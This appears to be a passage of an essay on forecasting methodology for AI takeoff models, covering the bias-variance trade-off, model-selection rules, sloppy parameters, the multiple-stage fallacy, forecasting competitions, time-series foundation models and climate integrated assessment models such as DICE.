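$$E\big[(Y-\hat f)^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(f-E[\hat f]\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

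No model can remove the noise in the outcomes it predicts. Leaving out a real cause adds bias, and estimating an extra parameter adds variance. So a new mechanism lowers the expected error only if it removes more squared bias than its estimated parameters add in variance.

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, uses this split to separate two aims that scientists often confuse. Someone explaining a process should keep bias as low as possible, while a forecaster should minimize total error, which sometimes means leaving out a cause known to be real.

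### The break-even rule

How large does a cause have to be before it is worth including? Hjort (2026), in *Estimation in moderately misspecified models*, compares a narrow model with a wider one that has one more parameter. Let $\delta$ be the difference between that parameter's true value and the value the narrow model assumes, $\kappa$ the standard error with which the data can estimate it, and $b$ the strength of its effect on the forecast. With everything scaled for sample size, the expected squared errors, apart from noise, are

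$$\text{narrow: } \tau_0^2 + b^2\delta^2, \qquad \text{wide: } \tau_0^2 + b^2\kappa^2,$$

where $\tau_0^2$ is variance that both models share. The narrow model is at least as good whenever $|\delta| \le \kappa$, which means that the omitted effect is no larger than one standard error of its estimate.

Suppose AI's help with research brings a milestone forward by 6 months, but this effect can be estimated from past data only to within 10 months. Leaving the effect out of the model adds 6 months of error, while including the estimate typically adds 10. If the true effect were 15 months, including an equally imprecise estimate would typically reduce the error from 15 months to 10.

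The factor $b$ cancels, so the rule is the same whichever quantity one forecasts. In forecasts far outside the data, the error from omitting a cause grows as the cause becomes more important, but the error from estimating it badly grows in proportion. The cancellation holds for one added parameter, a large sample and a modest departure from the narrow model. With several added parameters, the better model can depend on what one is forecasting.

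Significance tests are a poor substitute for this rule. Hjort calculates that the usual 5% test would detect an effect at the break-even point only 17% of the time. By the same formula, the test would miss an effect of two standard errors almost half the time, even though including it would halve the error from this source.

Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007), in *The Use of Simplified or Misspecified Models*, study the choice for linear models. As Shmueli presents their result, a regression that omits $q$ variables predicts better if

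$$q\sigma^2 > \beta_2^{\top} X_2^{\top}(I-H_1)X_2\beta_2.$$

The left side is the reduction in variance from omitting variables. On the right, $X_2$ holds the omitted variables, $\beta_2$ holds their true effects, and $(I-H_1)$ removes the part of $X_2$ that the remaining variables can reproduce. With one omitted variable, this reduces to Hjort's rule. The simpler model therefore does well when the data are noisy, the omitted effects are small, the sample is small, or the causes are correlated in the data.

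Data on AI progress meet most of these conditions. The record is short, and researchers and chips have increased while algorithms have improved, so their effects are hard to separate. But nobody thinks the effect of fully automated research would be small, so the rule doesn't settle the question for takeoff.

### Multiplying uncertain factors

Many forecasts multiply several estimates together. Suppose there are five factors, each uncertain by a factor of 3. If that is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, the true value has about a two-thirds chance of lying between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the variances add. For $n$ factors, each uncertain by a factor $s$, with correlation $\rho$ between every pair of errors, the product is uncertain by a factor of

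$$s^{\sqrt{n(1+(n-1)\rho)}}.$$

If the errors are independent, this is $3^{\sqrt5}$, or about 12. If they correlate at 0.5, it is $3^{\sqrt{15}}$, or about 70. Errors can correlate simply because one optimistic person made all five guesses.

A direct estimate of the whole quantity that is uncertain by a factor of 10 is slightly more precise than the product in the independent case and much more precise in the correlated one. But if the forecaster can estimate each part to within a factor of 1.5, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 2.5 when errors are independent and 4.8 when they correlate at 0.5. Breaking the problem into five parts is more precise than the direct estimate if the forecaster knows each part to within a factor of about 2.8 when errors are independent, or 1.8 when they correlate at 0.5.

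So decomposition helps when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. This is true of the price of a chip, but not of the research taste of an AI far beyond any human. Forecasters can also combine the two methods. If the direct estimate and the independent product have unrelated errors, a weighted average of their logarithms is uncertain by a factor of about 5.4, which is less than the uncertainty of either estimate alone.

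Large errors in effective compute can cause fairly small errors in dates. At the 13-fold yearly growth in METR's model, misjudging the effective compute a milestone requires by a factor of 12 moves the date by about a year, and misjudging it by a factor of 70 moves the date by 20 months. At the 3.6-fold yearly growth in Bio Anchors, the same errors move the date by about two years and more than three years, respectively. An error in the growth rate is worse in one respect, because its effect grows with the length of the forecast.

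### Why simpler curves can predict better

A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through ten data points exactly, including their measurement errors. It then carries those errors into the forecast. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how much to discount a good fit for this reason. In the form that Hjort uses, the Akaike information criterion is

$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2\log L_{\max} - 2p,$$

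where $L_{\max}$ is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the model and $p$ is the number of fitted parameters. The forecaster picks the model with the highest score. The penalty corrects for the amount by which a fitted model, on average, looks better on old data than it will on new data from the same process.

Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, argue that data can support a choice of which kind of curve to fit, because Akaike's result lets us estimate from the data how accurately each kind will predict. Philosophers had usually held that data can't determine this choice, so simplicity or background theory has to. On Forster and Sober's account, simplicity matters because it helps prediction, and a more complicated curve can still be the better choice if it fits the data sufficiently better.

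The criterion is a little stricter than the break-even rule. It adds a parameter when the square of the estimated effect, measured in standard errors, is above 2, whereas the most direct use of the break-even rule would add it when that square is above 1. Hjort finds that the criterion still adds a useless parameter about 16% of the time when the narrow model is exactly right.

Spanos (2010) objects, more fundamentally, that such criteria rank the models in a preselected list and assume that one of them is adequate. A forecaster could use AIC to choose the best of ten growth curves even though none of them accounts for AI doing the research.

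### When the numbers are guesses

AIC needs data and fitted parameters, so nobody can use it to decide whether a guessed parameter belongs in a takeoff model. A parameter guessed without looking at the data can't fit their noise, so it avoids the overfitting that AIC corrects for. But more data won't automatically improve the guess.

If a mechanism moves the date by $m$ months and the forecaster guesses $g$, leaving it out gives an error of $m$ and including it gives an error of $|g-m|$. Including it therefore lowers the error for any guess between 0 and $2m$. For example, if automation brings a date forward by 12 months, a guess of either 3 or 20 months gives a smaller error than leaving automation out.

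That standard is easy to meet, which is the best argument for putting rough guesses into a model. But it assumes that the rest of the forecast is right. If the model also omits a bottleneck that would delay the date by 12 months, the two omissions cancel, and adding automation alone makes the forecast worse.

### Sloppy models

Even good data may leave most of a model's parameters undetermined. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, illustrate this with a sum of decaying quantities,

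$$y(t) = \sum_i e^{-\theta_i t},$$

where an observer sees only the total. If one part decays a little more slowly and another a little faster, the total hardly changes. The data therefore can't identify any single decay rate, though they do restrict some combinations of rates.

To find those combinations, modellers use the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the predictions change as the parameters change. Its large eigenvalues correspond to "stiff" combinations, which the data determine well, and its small ones to "sloppy" combinations, which can vary enormously without spoiling the fit. In models from many fields, each eigenvalue is smaller than the one before by a roughly constant factor, so a few stiff combinations determine most of the model's behaviour. For example, one model of signalling inside cells had 48 parameters and 29 equations, but a version with 12 parameters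 and 6 equations fitted the same data and made the same predictions.

So a model with many unknown parameters can still be useful. Transtrum and colleagues defend the common practice of guessing most parameters and fitting a handful, as long as the fitted ones are enough to set the stiff combinations. Measuring parameters one at a time can work less well, because a single unmeasured parameter may leave the prediction very uncertain.

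Their defence holds only if the prediction depends on the same stiff parameter combinations as the data, which in practice usually means interpolating between things already observed. This condition matters a great deal for AI. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) makes the related point that sloppiness depends on both the model and the prediction, so a parameter that is irrelevant to one question can be decisive for another.

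Kwa's eight-parameter model illustrates this. With its mid-range exponents of 0.21 for labour and 0.69 for computing power, research output rises 2.24-fold in a year when labour doubles and computing power grows 2.6-fold. Exponents of 0.42 and 0.54 give the same 2.24-fold rise, so the two versions would be indistinguishable in a record where both inputs grew at those steady rates. But automation multiplies only the labour term. Once AI does 99% of the tasks, concentrating people on the remaining 1% raises research output 2.6-fold in the first version and 6.9-fold in the second.

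The balance between labour and computing power barely affects the date Kwa's model gives for 99% automation, but it strongly affects the speed of research afterwards. A model's timeline can therefore be robust to an assumption that greatly changes its takeoff forecast. That forecast is even less reliable if different growth curves, and not just different parameters, fit the historical data equally well.

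Unidentified parameters also make the starting ranges more important. *Far from Asymptopia* (2022) compares models with 1 to 26 parameters that all describe the same data with the same noise. The Jeffreys prior, a standard rule for choosing starting probabilities, gave increasingly biased results as irrelevant parameters were added. A prior designed around what the data could distinguish was almost unaffected by parameters beyond the third. The bias therefore came mostly from a seemingly neutral way of assigning ranges to the extra parameters, rather than from the parameters themselves.

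### Whether more detail widens the forecast

In *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) studied models that, like takeoff models, have no data to check them against. They treated each parameter as random and divided the variance of the output among the parameters and their interactions, which are the joint effects of two or more parameters beyond what each does alone.

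From this they get two measures of a model's effective size:

- $k_t$ is the number of influential parameters, meaning those that account for more than 5% of the output variance once their interactions count too.
- $k_s$ is the size of the largest interactions needed to explain 99% of the variance. If single parameters and pairs are enough, $k_s = 2$.

The team then generated more than two million artificial models by randomly combining 13 kinds of mathematical function and switching interactions on or off. The spread of outputs tended to grow with the number of parameters and with the size of the interactions. Interactions mattered more, since adding them increased the spread even with the number of parameters fixed at 15, while adding parameters without the higher interactions didn't necessarily increase it.

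They found the same tendency in real models. One follows radioactive material from a waste store through a buffer and then rock to people who drink the water. The number of influential parameters rises from 1 to 2, then 5, then 6 along the way, and uncertainty jumps most when the material enters the rock. The team concluded that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer instead of the dose to people. In three models of COVID-19, adding vaccination to the simplest one hardly changed the range of results, but adding different vaccination strategies widened it noticeably.

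Puy and Saltelli (2022), in *Mind the hubris*, give a geometric reason to expect this. If each parameter's range is one side of a box, the corners outside the largest ball that fits inside it take up 21% of the space with two parameters, 47% with three and 99.7% with ten. Interactions tend to be strongest in the corners. A model with $k$ parameters has $2^k-k-1$ possible interactions among them, or 4 for three parameters and about 8.6 billion for 33. Puy and Saltelli warn that modellers who can't explore this space will report results that look more precise than they are.

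That warning applies best to climate or epidemic models that take days to run. AI takeoff models run quickly enough for 10,000 random draws, which measure the spread of their results about as well with 33 parameters as with 8.

### A wide range may be the honest one

All of this concerns the spread of a model's outputs, which isn't the same as its error. Puy and colleagues had no outcomes to measure accuracy against, and they recommend modelling responsibly rather than treating simplicity as a virtue in itself. Their waste example also compares forecasts of different things, since a model that stops at the buffer has a narrower spread of outputs but doesn't predict anybody's dose.

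A model that ignores an uncertain cause, or fixes it at one value, leaves the uncertainty from that cause out of its forecast. When a modeller later adds the cause with a realistic range, the forecast widens, but part of what looks like new uncertainty already existed and had been left out.

The team also estimated how much water farmers need for irrigation, which requires an equation for evaporation from a reference crop. About 50 such equations exist, and two of the most popular can differ by a factor of 2 or more. When the team selected between those two at random, the number of influential parameters in the final stage rose only from 5 to 6, but the range of results became much wider than with either equation alone. A simpler model that used only one equation would have given an unjustifiably narrow forecast.

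Hjort proves something similar for fitted models. If a narrow model omits anything that affects the forecast, its confidence intervals cover the truth less often than they should. A nominal 90% interval has only 85% coverage when the bias is 0.54 of the narrow model's standard error, and 80% when it is 0.77. This happens even when the narrow model gives the more accurate point estimate. Hjort suggests taking the central estimate from the narrow model and the interval from the wide one. AI forecasters could easily do the same.

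A trend line is also reliable only while the causes of the trend keep behaving as they did. Suppose a milestone needs a thousandfold increase in effective compute. At 13-fold growth a year, that takes 2.7 years. If companies stopped adding chips but algorithms still improved fivefold a year, it would take 4.3 years, and probably longer in practice, since research on algorithms needs chips too. The trend line would not reflect this delay until new data fell below it. A modeller whose model includes a term for chips can adjust the forecast at once, if they have noticed that chip supply has changed and have a reasonable estimate of the effect.

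### Omissions push dates in a known direction

Many omissions bias a forecast in one direction, which variance calculations miss because they treat errors as equally likely to go either way. If AI has to pass through several steps in sequence, the total time is the sum of the steps, and no step takes less than zero time. Adding a required step that the model omitted can therefore move the predicted date later but not earlier. The same is true of required steps that run in parallel, since the milestone isn't reached until the slowest one is finished.

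Feedback does the opposite by making capability grow faster, so the same distance takes less time. A stretch that would take three years at today's speed takes about 20 months if the speed rises steadily with distance, reaching three times today's by the end.

A forecaster can therefore get an early or late date by choosing which kind of detail to include, even if every estimate is fair. Someone who worries about bottlenecks will think of more bottlenecks. Davidson's sequence of 8, 12 and 5 years shows how much the result can change when a modeller adds one kind of detail and then the other. If a model omits both kinds, the errors partly cancel, which may be one reason that crude trend lines sometimes do reasonably well. But this is luck, because the two errors need not be the same size.

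### The multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known warning about adding steps is Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which criticizes forecasters who list everything that must happen before an outcome, assign each item a probability, and multiply. The main example is Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance and concluded that Trump had about a 2% chance overall. After Trump passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put that chance at 74%.

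Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes in forecasts that multiply the probabilities of successive stages. Forecasters forget that each probability should assume success at every earlier stage, and that such success would usually mean they had underestimated the candidate or technology. They overlook other routes to the outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely. If ten stages each have a 95% chance given the ones before, the outcome has a 60% chance, but a cautious forecaster who gives each stage 90% gets 35%.

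Errors that all go the same way are more dangerous than random errors. Five independent errors of a factor of 1.5 combine into a factor of about 2.5, because some go up and others down. If all five go the same way, they combine into a factor of 7.6.

Several readers objected to calling this a fallacy. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct arithmetic, and a critic who only counts the stages hasn't found a mistake. One reader said that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme, had used the method all the time. Another worried more about people who are overconfident because their models are too simple. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance that cryonics works was Yudkowsky's most extreme example, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). One reader of the reply thought that Kaufman hadn't made the alleged mistakes. After earlier discussion,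 Kaufman had already made a version of the estimate without the steps that seemed very likely to succeed.

Another reader's objection is harder to answer. By this reader's account, Kaufman's estimate used about 30 probabilities and implied roughly a 3% chance that freezing somebody and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, the reason would probably be something like cryonics becoming popular and well funded, which would also improve the odds at most later stages. Few people can properly adjust 30 numbers for that. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, goes further, arguing that the method gives systematically low answers even when people try to use conditional probabilities.

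The critics of the label are right about the arithmetic, and Yudkowsky is right about how people tend to choose the numbers. A takeoff simulation can produce the same error even if nobody multiplies probabilities by hand. Suppose takeoff has three stages, each with a 20% chance of being very fast. If the simulation draws them independently, all three are fast in fewer than 1% of runs. But if a common cause, such as research ideas staying easy to find, determines whether all of them are fast, the chance is 20%.

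## Simulation experiments and forecasting competitions

The break-even rule implies that a forecaster with little data can predict more accurately by leaving out a cause known to be real. Researchers can test this by generating data from equations they choose, estimating those equations' parameters from the data, and checking whether the fitted equations forecast better than a simpler model.

### When the true model loses

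Fishing fleets usually record their catch and the time they spent fishing, but often not the age of the fish. In *Are Age-Structured Models Appropriate for Catch-Effort Data?* (1985), Ludwig and Walters simulated such records for a stock in which age mattered. They estimated the optimal amount of fishing for the stock, once with the age-structured model that had produced the data and once with a simpler model that ignored age. The simpler model often did as well as the correct one or better, because the records held too little information to estimate the correct model's extra parameters accurately.

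Fisheries scientists say that a record lacks contrast if fishing only increases and the stock only shrinks. In that case, a large unproductive stock and a small productive one can leave similar records. Scientists could tell them apart if the record included a period in which fishing fell and the stock recovered. AI has had no comparable period in which its inputs fell.

Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013), in *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, gave a mechanistic model of an animal population the correct equations and estimated its parameters by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way of searching for values that fit. They compared it with a model-free method, which looks for past moments when the population was behaving as it is now and forecasts whatever happened next. The model-free method gave the most accurate short-term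 forecasts, even though it used only one of the system's variables. The parameter search for the mechanistic model had often settled on values far from the true ones.

Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does "model-free" forecasting really outperform the "true" model?*, blamed the estimation method. They went back to the simplest of the four population models, the logistic map:

$$N_{t+1} = r N_t\left(1-\frac{N_t}{K}\right).$$

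Here $N_t$ is the population at step $t$, $r$ is its growth rate and $K$ is the carrying capacity. The simulation also multiplies the population by a small random factor at each step and adds a larger error to each observation. At $r = 3.7$ the population is chaotic, so two runs that start almost equal soon become unrelated.

The usual way of fitting the model fails when the model is chaotic. Suppose the population varies around its mean with standard deviation $\sigma$. After enough steps, a run of the true model varies as much as the real population but is uncorrelated with it. The difference between them has variance $\sigma^2+\sigma^2$, so the typical error is $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, while a model that always predicts the mean has a typical error of only $\sigma$. Over a long record, the fitting procedure therefore selects a wrong value of $r$ that gives a stable population over the true value.

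Hartig and Dormann split the 50 observations into ten runs of five, which are too short for chaos to dominate, and fitted the model to those. Their estimates of $r$ were almost unbiased, and their short-term forecasts were better than the ones Perretti and colleagues had reported for model-free methods. At long range, forecasts made with the true parameters were still less accurate than predicting the mean. The extra error comes from relying on a single run. Averaging many runs from slightly different starting points would remove most of it, because the runs spread out around the mean.

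So correct equations don't guarantee good forecasts, but in this case a better fitting method was enough to fix the forecasts. Hartig and Dormann expected the other three population models to behave the same way but didn't test them. A later reply, *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?*, adds that ecologists can check whether a fitted mechanistic model is likely to fail, whereas the reliability of model-free forecasts is unknown.

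AI forecasters are worse off than either side in this dispute because they don't know the correct equations. They could still run the same test by simulating a history from their own takeoff model, keeping only as many data points as exist today, and checking whether the fitting procedure recovers the parameters they put in. A procedure that fails this test, where the equations are correct by construction, won't recover the parameters from real data either.

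Modeling mechanisms can improve forecasts of real populations. Gelman (2012), in *The last word on the Canadian lynx series*, describes a small predator–prey model that Cavan Reilly and Angelique Zeringue fitted to 80 years of lynx numbers. Over the next 34 years, its typical error was 1,480 animals. A standard statistical model with more than twice as many parameters had an error of 1,600, even though it had been fitted to the whole record, including those 34 years. When fitted to only the first 80 years, models of that statistical type did far worse, and Gelman points out that their forecasts quickly settled at the mean. The predator–prey model was the simpler of the two, and it also described what makes lynx numbers rise and fall.

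### Green and Armstrong's review

*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015), the best-known case for simplicity, collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers. Simple methods were more accurate than complex ones, or about as accurate, in 81 of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave usable numbers, complex methods had 27% more error on average.

Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand how it works, how it represents prior knowledge, how its parts fit together and how the forecast bears on their decision. They explicitly don't define simplicity by the number of variables. One model they count as a success for simplicity forecasts US presidential elections using 27 causal variables, all given equal weight. The variables came from regression models, and the equal-weight model's error was 48% lower than that of the typical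 regression model among them. Breaking a problem into parts also counts as simple if users can follow it.

The review therefore can't show that a takeoff model with eight parameters should beat one with 33. The election result suggests only that estimating the weight of each cause did more harm than including too many causes when there were few elections to learn from.

Green and Armstrong's selection of studies is also open to question. They searched online, followed references, wrote to researchers, and asked specifically for cases in which complexity had helped, which is more than many reviewers do. But they judged for themselves which methods were complex, and they set aside most of the studies that readers suggested, usually because those studies equated complexity with the number of variables. One research team disputed their reading of its neural-network results. Armstrong had also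 reached much the same conclusion in a 1984 review, so he already had a view on the question. Green and Armstrong published their ratings so that others could redo them, and they describe their assessments as crude and the review as not comprehensive.

*Is there a golden rule?* (2015), a commentary in the same journal issue, responded to a companion article that urged forecasters to be conservative. It accepted the advice for the average case but warned against applying it automatically. Alroomi, Karamatzanis and Nikolopoulos (2022) later contrasted Green and Armstrong's claim that complexity always harms accuracy with the methods that were winning competitions.

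### The Makridakis competitions

In the forecasting competitions named after Spyros Makridakis, the organisers hold back the end of many data series and entrants try to predict it.

| Competition | Series | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M (1982) | 1,001 | The two simplest suitable methods had 34% less error than the more complex ones on average |
| M2 (1993) | 23 monthly series | Simple methods had 27% less error than seven more complex ones on average |
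| M3 (2000) | 3,003 | Simple methods had about 1% less error than 17 more complex ones on average |
| M4 (2018) | 100,000 | A hybrid of statistics and machine learning had nearly 10% less error than a combination of simple methods |
| M5 (2020) | 42,840 | The winner, using machine learning, had 22.4% less error than the best simple benchmark |

The first three results, from Green and Armstrong, compare averages, while the last two compare the winner with a benchmark. This difference explains some of the apparent reversal. Green and Armstrong also suspect that the gap narrowed in M3 because entrants had learned from the earlier competitions and based more of their methods on simple ones.

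Machine learning had mixed results in the M4 forecasting competition. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than a combination of three simple methods, according to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020). Uber's *M4 Forecasting Competition* describes the winning method, by Slawek Smyl of Uber, which joined a neural network to hand-written formulas for exponential smoothing, a weighted average in which recent values count for more. The organisers report in the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions* that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical approaches.

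M5 was the first clear win for pure machine learning. Entrants had to forecast 28 days of sales at Walmart (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). The winner, an undergraduate named YeonJun Im, trained 220 models with LightGBM, which builds a long sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Im forecast each product in each store with a plain average of six of these models. The third-placed team averaged 43 neural networks.

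The winners also used information about causes, such as prices, promotions and holidays. The organisers ran the same smoothing method with and without promotions and special events. Including them reduced the error by about 6% overall and by 25% for Walmart's total sales, but made forecasts for individual products in individual stores very slightly worse. Forecasters know the dates of holidays in advance, but somebody who adds chip supply to a takeoff model has to forecast that supply as well.

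The top 50 teams' gains followed a similar pattern, averaging 40% over the best simple benchmark on total sales but only 3% on individual products, where chance dominates. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, found that even the winner beat the benchmark on only 58.5% of the series. On 19.3% of them, the benchmark was more accurate than any of the top five entries.

Kolassa also thinks forecasters have paid too little attention to the fact that only 415 of the 5,507 teams (7.5%) beat the benchmark. He thinks Walmart's steady prices probably made its sales unusually easy for a simple method to forecast, and some teams may have lost interest. Still, more than half the teams did over 13% worse than the benchmark. If most of them used machine learning, as the organisers assume, then averaging the entries' results as Green and Armstrong did would make M5 another case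 where complex methods did worse than simple ones.

Forecasters who can test methods on past outcomes can pick a good one, so the best competition entries matter more to them than the average. Takeoff modellers have to choose before they can run such tests, so they should expect something closer to the average. Choosing was hard in M5 even with years of sales data to practise on. Of the 672 teams that submitted at least one forecast that would have beaten the benchmark, only 415 chose one as their final entry.

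### Foundation models for time series

Time-series foundation models extend learning across series. Developers train one model on a huge collection of series from many fields, and users apply it to a series it hasn't seen. If this worked reliably, it would help people who have only one short record. So far the evidence is shaky. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) notes that independent evaluations have already found the claims for these models fragile, and *It's TIME* (2026) finds that gains on the popular benchmarks have been slowing.

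Benchmark data often come from the same public archives as the models' training data. *TSFMAudit* (2026) warns that this overlap can make a model look better on new data than it is. The main comparison in *TS-ICL* (2026) excludes two prominent models, Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM 2.5, because their training data reportedly overlap with 28% and 10% of the tasks in one benchmark, respectively. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), nobody has yet done a large-scale audit that could verify claims based on the standard archives.

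It also isn't clear how much the overlap inflates scores. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) tested four versions of the Chronos model on rain gauges that were in its training files and on similar gauges that weren't. The gauges in the training files were slightly harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, the team estimated any advantage from having seen a gauge's data at under 6%. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Meyer and colleagues in which training a small model on related series from the same dates changed its error by about 12% on average.

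Testing on data recorded after a model's release can mislead, because some periods are easier to forecast than others. In Yang and colleagues' data, rainfall from 2024 onwards was easier to forecast than rainfall from 2010 to 2014, and the difference was about twice as large as the effect they wanted to measure.

The choice of error measure can also hide differences between forecasting models. On one common measure, the version of Chronos with 46 million parameters scored exactly the same as always forecasting no rain. Moving from the smallest version, with 20 million parameters, to any larger one, up to 709 million, left the score unchanged on at least 97% of the test periods. About 73% of days are dry, so the median forecast is usually zero whatever else the model has learned. A measure that scores the whole range of possible outcomes does vary with the model. Before using a score to judge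 whether extra parameters help, it is worth checking that it can detect such differences.

### Models of the economy

Structural models of the economy resemble takeoff models more closely than sales forecasts do, because economists write down the causes and how they interact. Green and Armstrong cite five studies of systems of simultaneous equations, in which each variable can affect the others. These systems didn't forecast more accurately than simpler methods in any of the five studies, although econometricians had expected them to since the middle of the twentieth century.

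Simple baselines are hard to beat even when the cause seems well understood. In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (2001), Atkeson and Ohanian tested three sets of forecasts from models that predict US inflation from unemployment, a relation that economists had long relied on. Over 15 years, none was more accurate than assuming that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the past year.

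Studies of economic forecasting have found similar results on narrower subjects. Fildes, Wei and Ismail (2011), whose work Green and Armstrong also review, forecast air passenger traffic one to three years ahead with ten econometric models. Exponential smoothing used less information than these models but had 10.8% less error than the average of the ten.

Unemployment may still affect inflation, and income may still affect air travel, despite these results. A no-change forecast can't estimate what a new policy would do, so an economist may need a structural model for that.

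### Where the complexity comes from

The M5 winner's models were far more complicated than any of these economic ones, but there was far more data to set their parameters. Walmart supplied daily sales of 3,049 products in ten stores over 1,913 days, about 58 million figures, and a pattern learned from one product could improve the forecast for another. A model of one economy or one fish stock can be fitted to only a single history, so its builder has to supply much of the detail by hand.

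Neural networks did badly with less data. In a 2011 competition with at most 111 series, the typical neural network was 4% less accurate than a forecast of no change. Neural networks had improved by the time of M5, so the amount of data explains only part of the difference. Having many series is also not enough. Pure machine learning lost in M4, which had more than twice as many series as M5. Most of M4's series were unrelated to one another, while M5's covered the same days and often moved together.

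Complexity can improve forecasts when a model learns it from many related examples. Mechanisms that a modeller specifies by hand and estimates from a short record often don't improve them, although a small one can if it captures the main cause, as in the lynx model. Takeoff models with dozens of guessed parameters are much more like the economic models than like the M5 winner.

### How takeoff differs from all these tests

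There is only one history of AI, and it contains no takeoffs. So a modeller can't learn the pattern of a takeoff from thousands of examples, as Im learned the pattern of weekly sales. A foundation model trained on rainfall and sales has no takeoffs in its training data either.

AI forecasts also reach much further ahead, relative to their data, than the competitions' forecasts. M5 entrants used more than five years of sales data to predict the next 28 days, which extended the record by about 1.5%. METR's time-horizon series starts in 2019, so a three-year forecast extends it by about 40%. The competitions therefore provide little evidence about which methods are accurate that far ahead on so little data.

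The biggest difference between these competitions and AI takeoff is that, in takeoff, forecasters expect the process itself to change. Walmart's customers shopped in roughly the same way in the test month as in the months before. If AI takes over AI research, the people whose work produced the existing trend will no longer be doing most of the research. A similar problem arises in epidemiology, where a curve fitted during a lockdown shouldn't be expected to predict what happens once the lockdown ends, as *An algebraic formula, deep learning and a novel SEIR-type model* explains. A mechanistic model can represent the change, but its many parameters are hard to determine from the available data.

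For forecasts of the next year or so, while people still do much of the research, the competitions are a good reason to start with a simple trend and add a mechanism only if it is shown to improve the forecast. They provide much less evidence about the takeoff afterwards.

One way to forecast something with no history is to borrow from similar cases. Green and Armstrong report that when Wright and Stern compared forecasts for new products, those based on the sales of analogous products had 43% less error than three established complex models. A takeoff forecaster could borrow from earlier cases of automation. They would first have to decide which cases resemble AI improving itself, and they couldn't check that choice the way Wright and Stern could check theirs against sales.

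## Climate and energy models against their critics and the record

Climate researchers have spent more than fifty years forecasting a change with no close precedent, using models that range from a few equations to simulations that need a supercomputer. Enough time has passed to compare many of their early forecasts with what happened. Economists later added their own equations to the physical models to estimate what warming will cost, but they had much less evidence. Takeoff models resemble both the physical and the economic parts of this work, but they are closer to the economic part.

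### How DICE puts a price on emissions

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, built one of the first integrated assessment models of climate change in the early 1990s. Epoch AI's *GATE* takes its label from this tradition. The best-known example is Nordhaus's DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate and Economy). In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018) use a version with 25 dynamic equations that treats the world as a single region. The calculation runs in a chain:

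- The economy produces goods and emits carbon dioxide.
- The gas accumulates in the atmosphere and raises the temperature. How far it does so depends largely on climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide.
- A damage function converts the warming into lost output.
- A discount rate converts losses in different years into a value today.

The main result is the social cost of carbon, which is today's value of all the future damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. A modeller can calculate it by running the model with and without the extra ton and adding up the discounted differences in damage. A US government working group ran DICE and two other models, PAGE and FUND, and settled on \$21 a ton, which it later raised to \$33 and then \$39.

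Most of the damage lies decades ahead, so the discount rate has an enormous effect. At an annual rate $R$, damage $D$ that occurs in $t$ years is worth $D/(1+R)^t$ today. For a trillion dollars of damage a century away, that gives:

| Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|
| 1% | \$370 billion |
| 2% | \$138 billion |
| 3% | \$52 billion |
| 5.5% | \$4.7 billion |

Economists often build the rate from three numbers:

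$$R = \delta + \eta g.$$

Here $\delta$ is the yearly reduction in the weight given to future people's welfare, $g$ is the growth rate of consumption per person, and $\eta$ sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Nordhaus used $\delta = 1.5\%$ and $\eta = 2$ to try to match market data, which gives a discount rate of 5.5% if consumption grows 2% a year. Nicholas Stern, whose 2007 review for the British government called for immediate and drastic cuts in emissions, argued on ethical grounds for a $\delta$ near zero and used $\eta = 1$, which gives about 2% for the same growth. The difference in discount rates alone makes damage a century away count 29 times as much in Stern's calculation as in Nordhaus's.

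### Pindyck's case against the models

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, thinks integrated assessment models are "close to useless" for choosing policy. His first argument in *Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2013) is that modellers have wide freedom to choose their inputs. Nordhaus estimated the social cost of carbon at around \$11 to \$20 a ton, while Stern's conclusions implied more than \$200, largely because they made different assumptions. A modeller who already favours strict limits on emissions can choose a low discount rate and get a result that supports them.

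AI forecasts also have inputs that dominate the result, such as whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last, which moves the AI Futures Model's date from 2028 to 2049. Forecasters can eventually learn the answer to that question, whereas no measurement could settle the discount rate, because it is partly an ethical choice. Until they learn it, a modeller has much the same freedom that Pindyck complains of.

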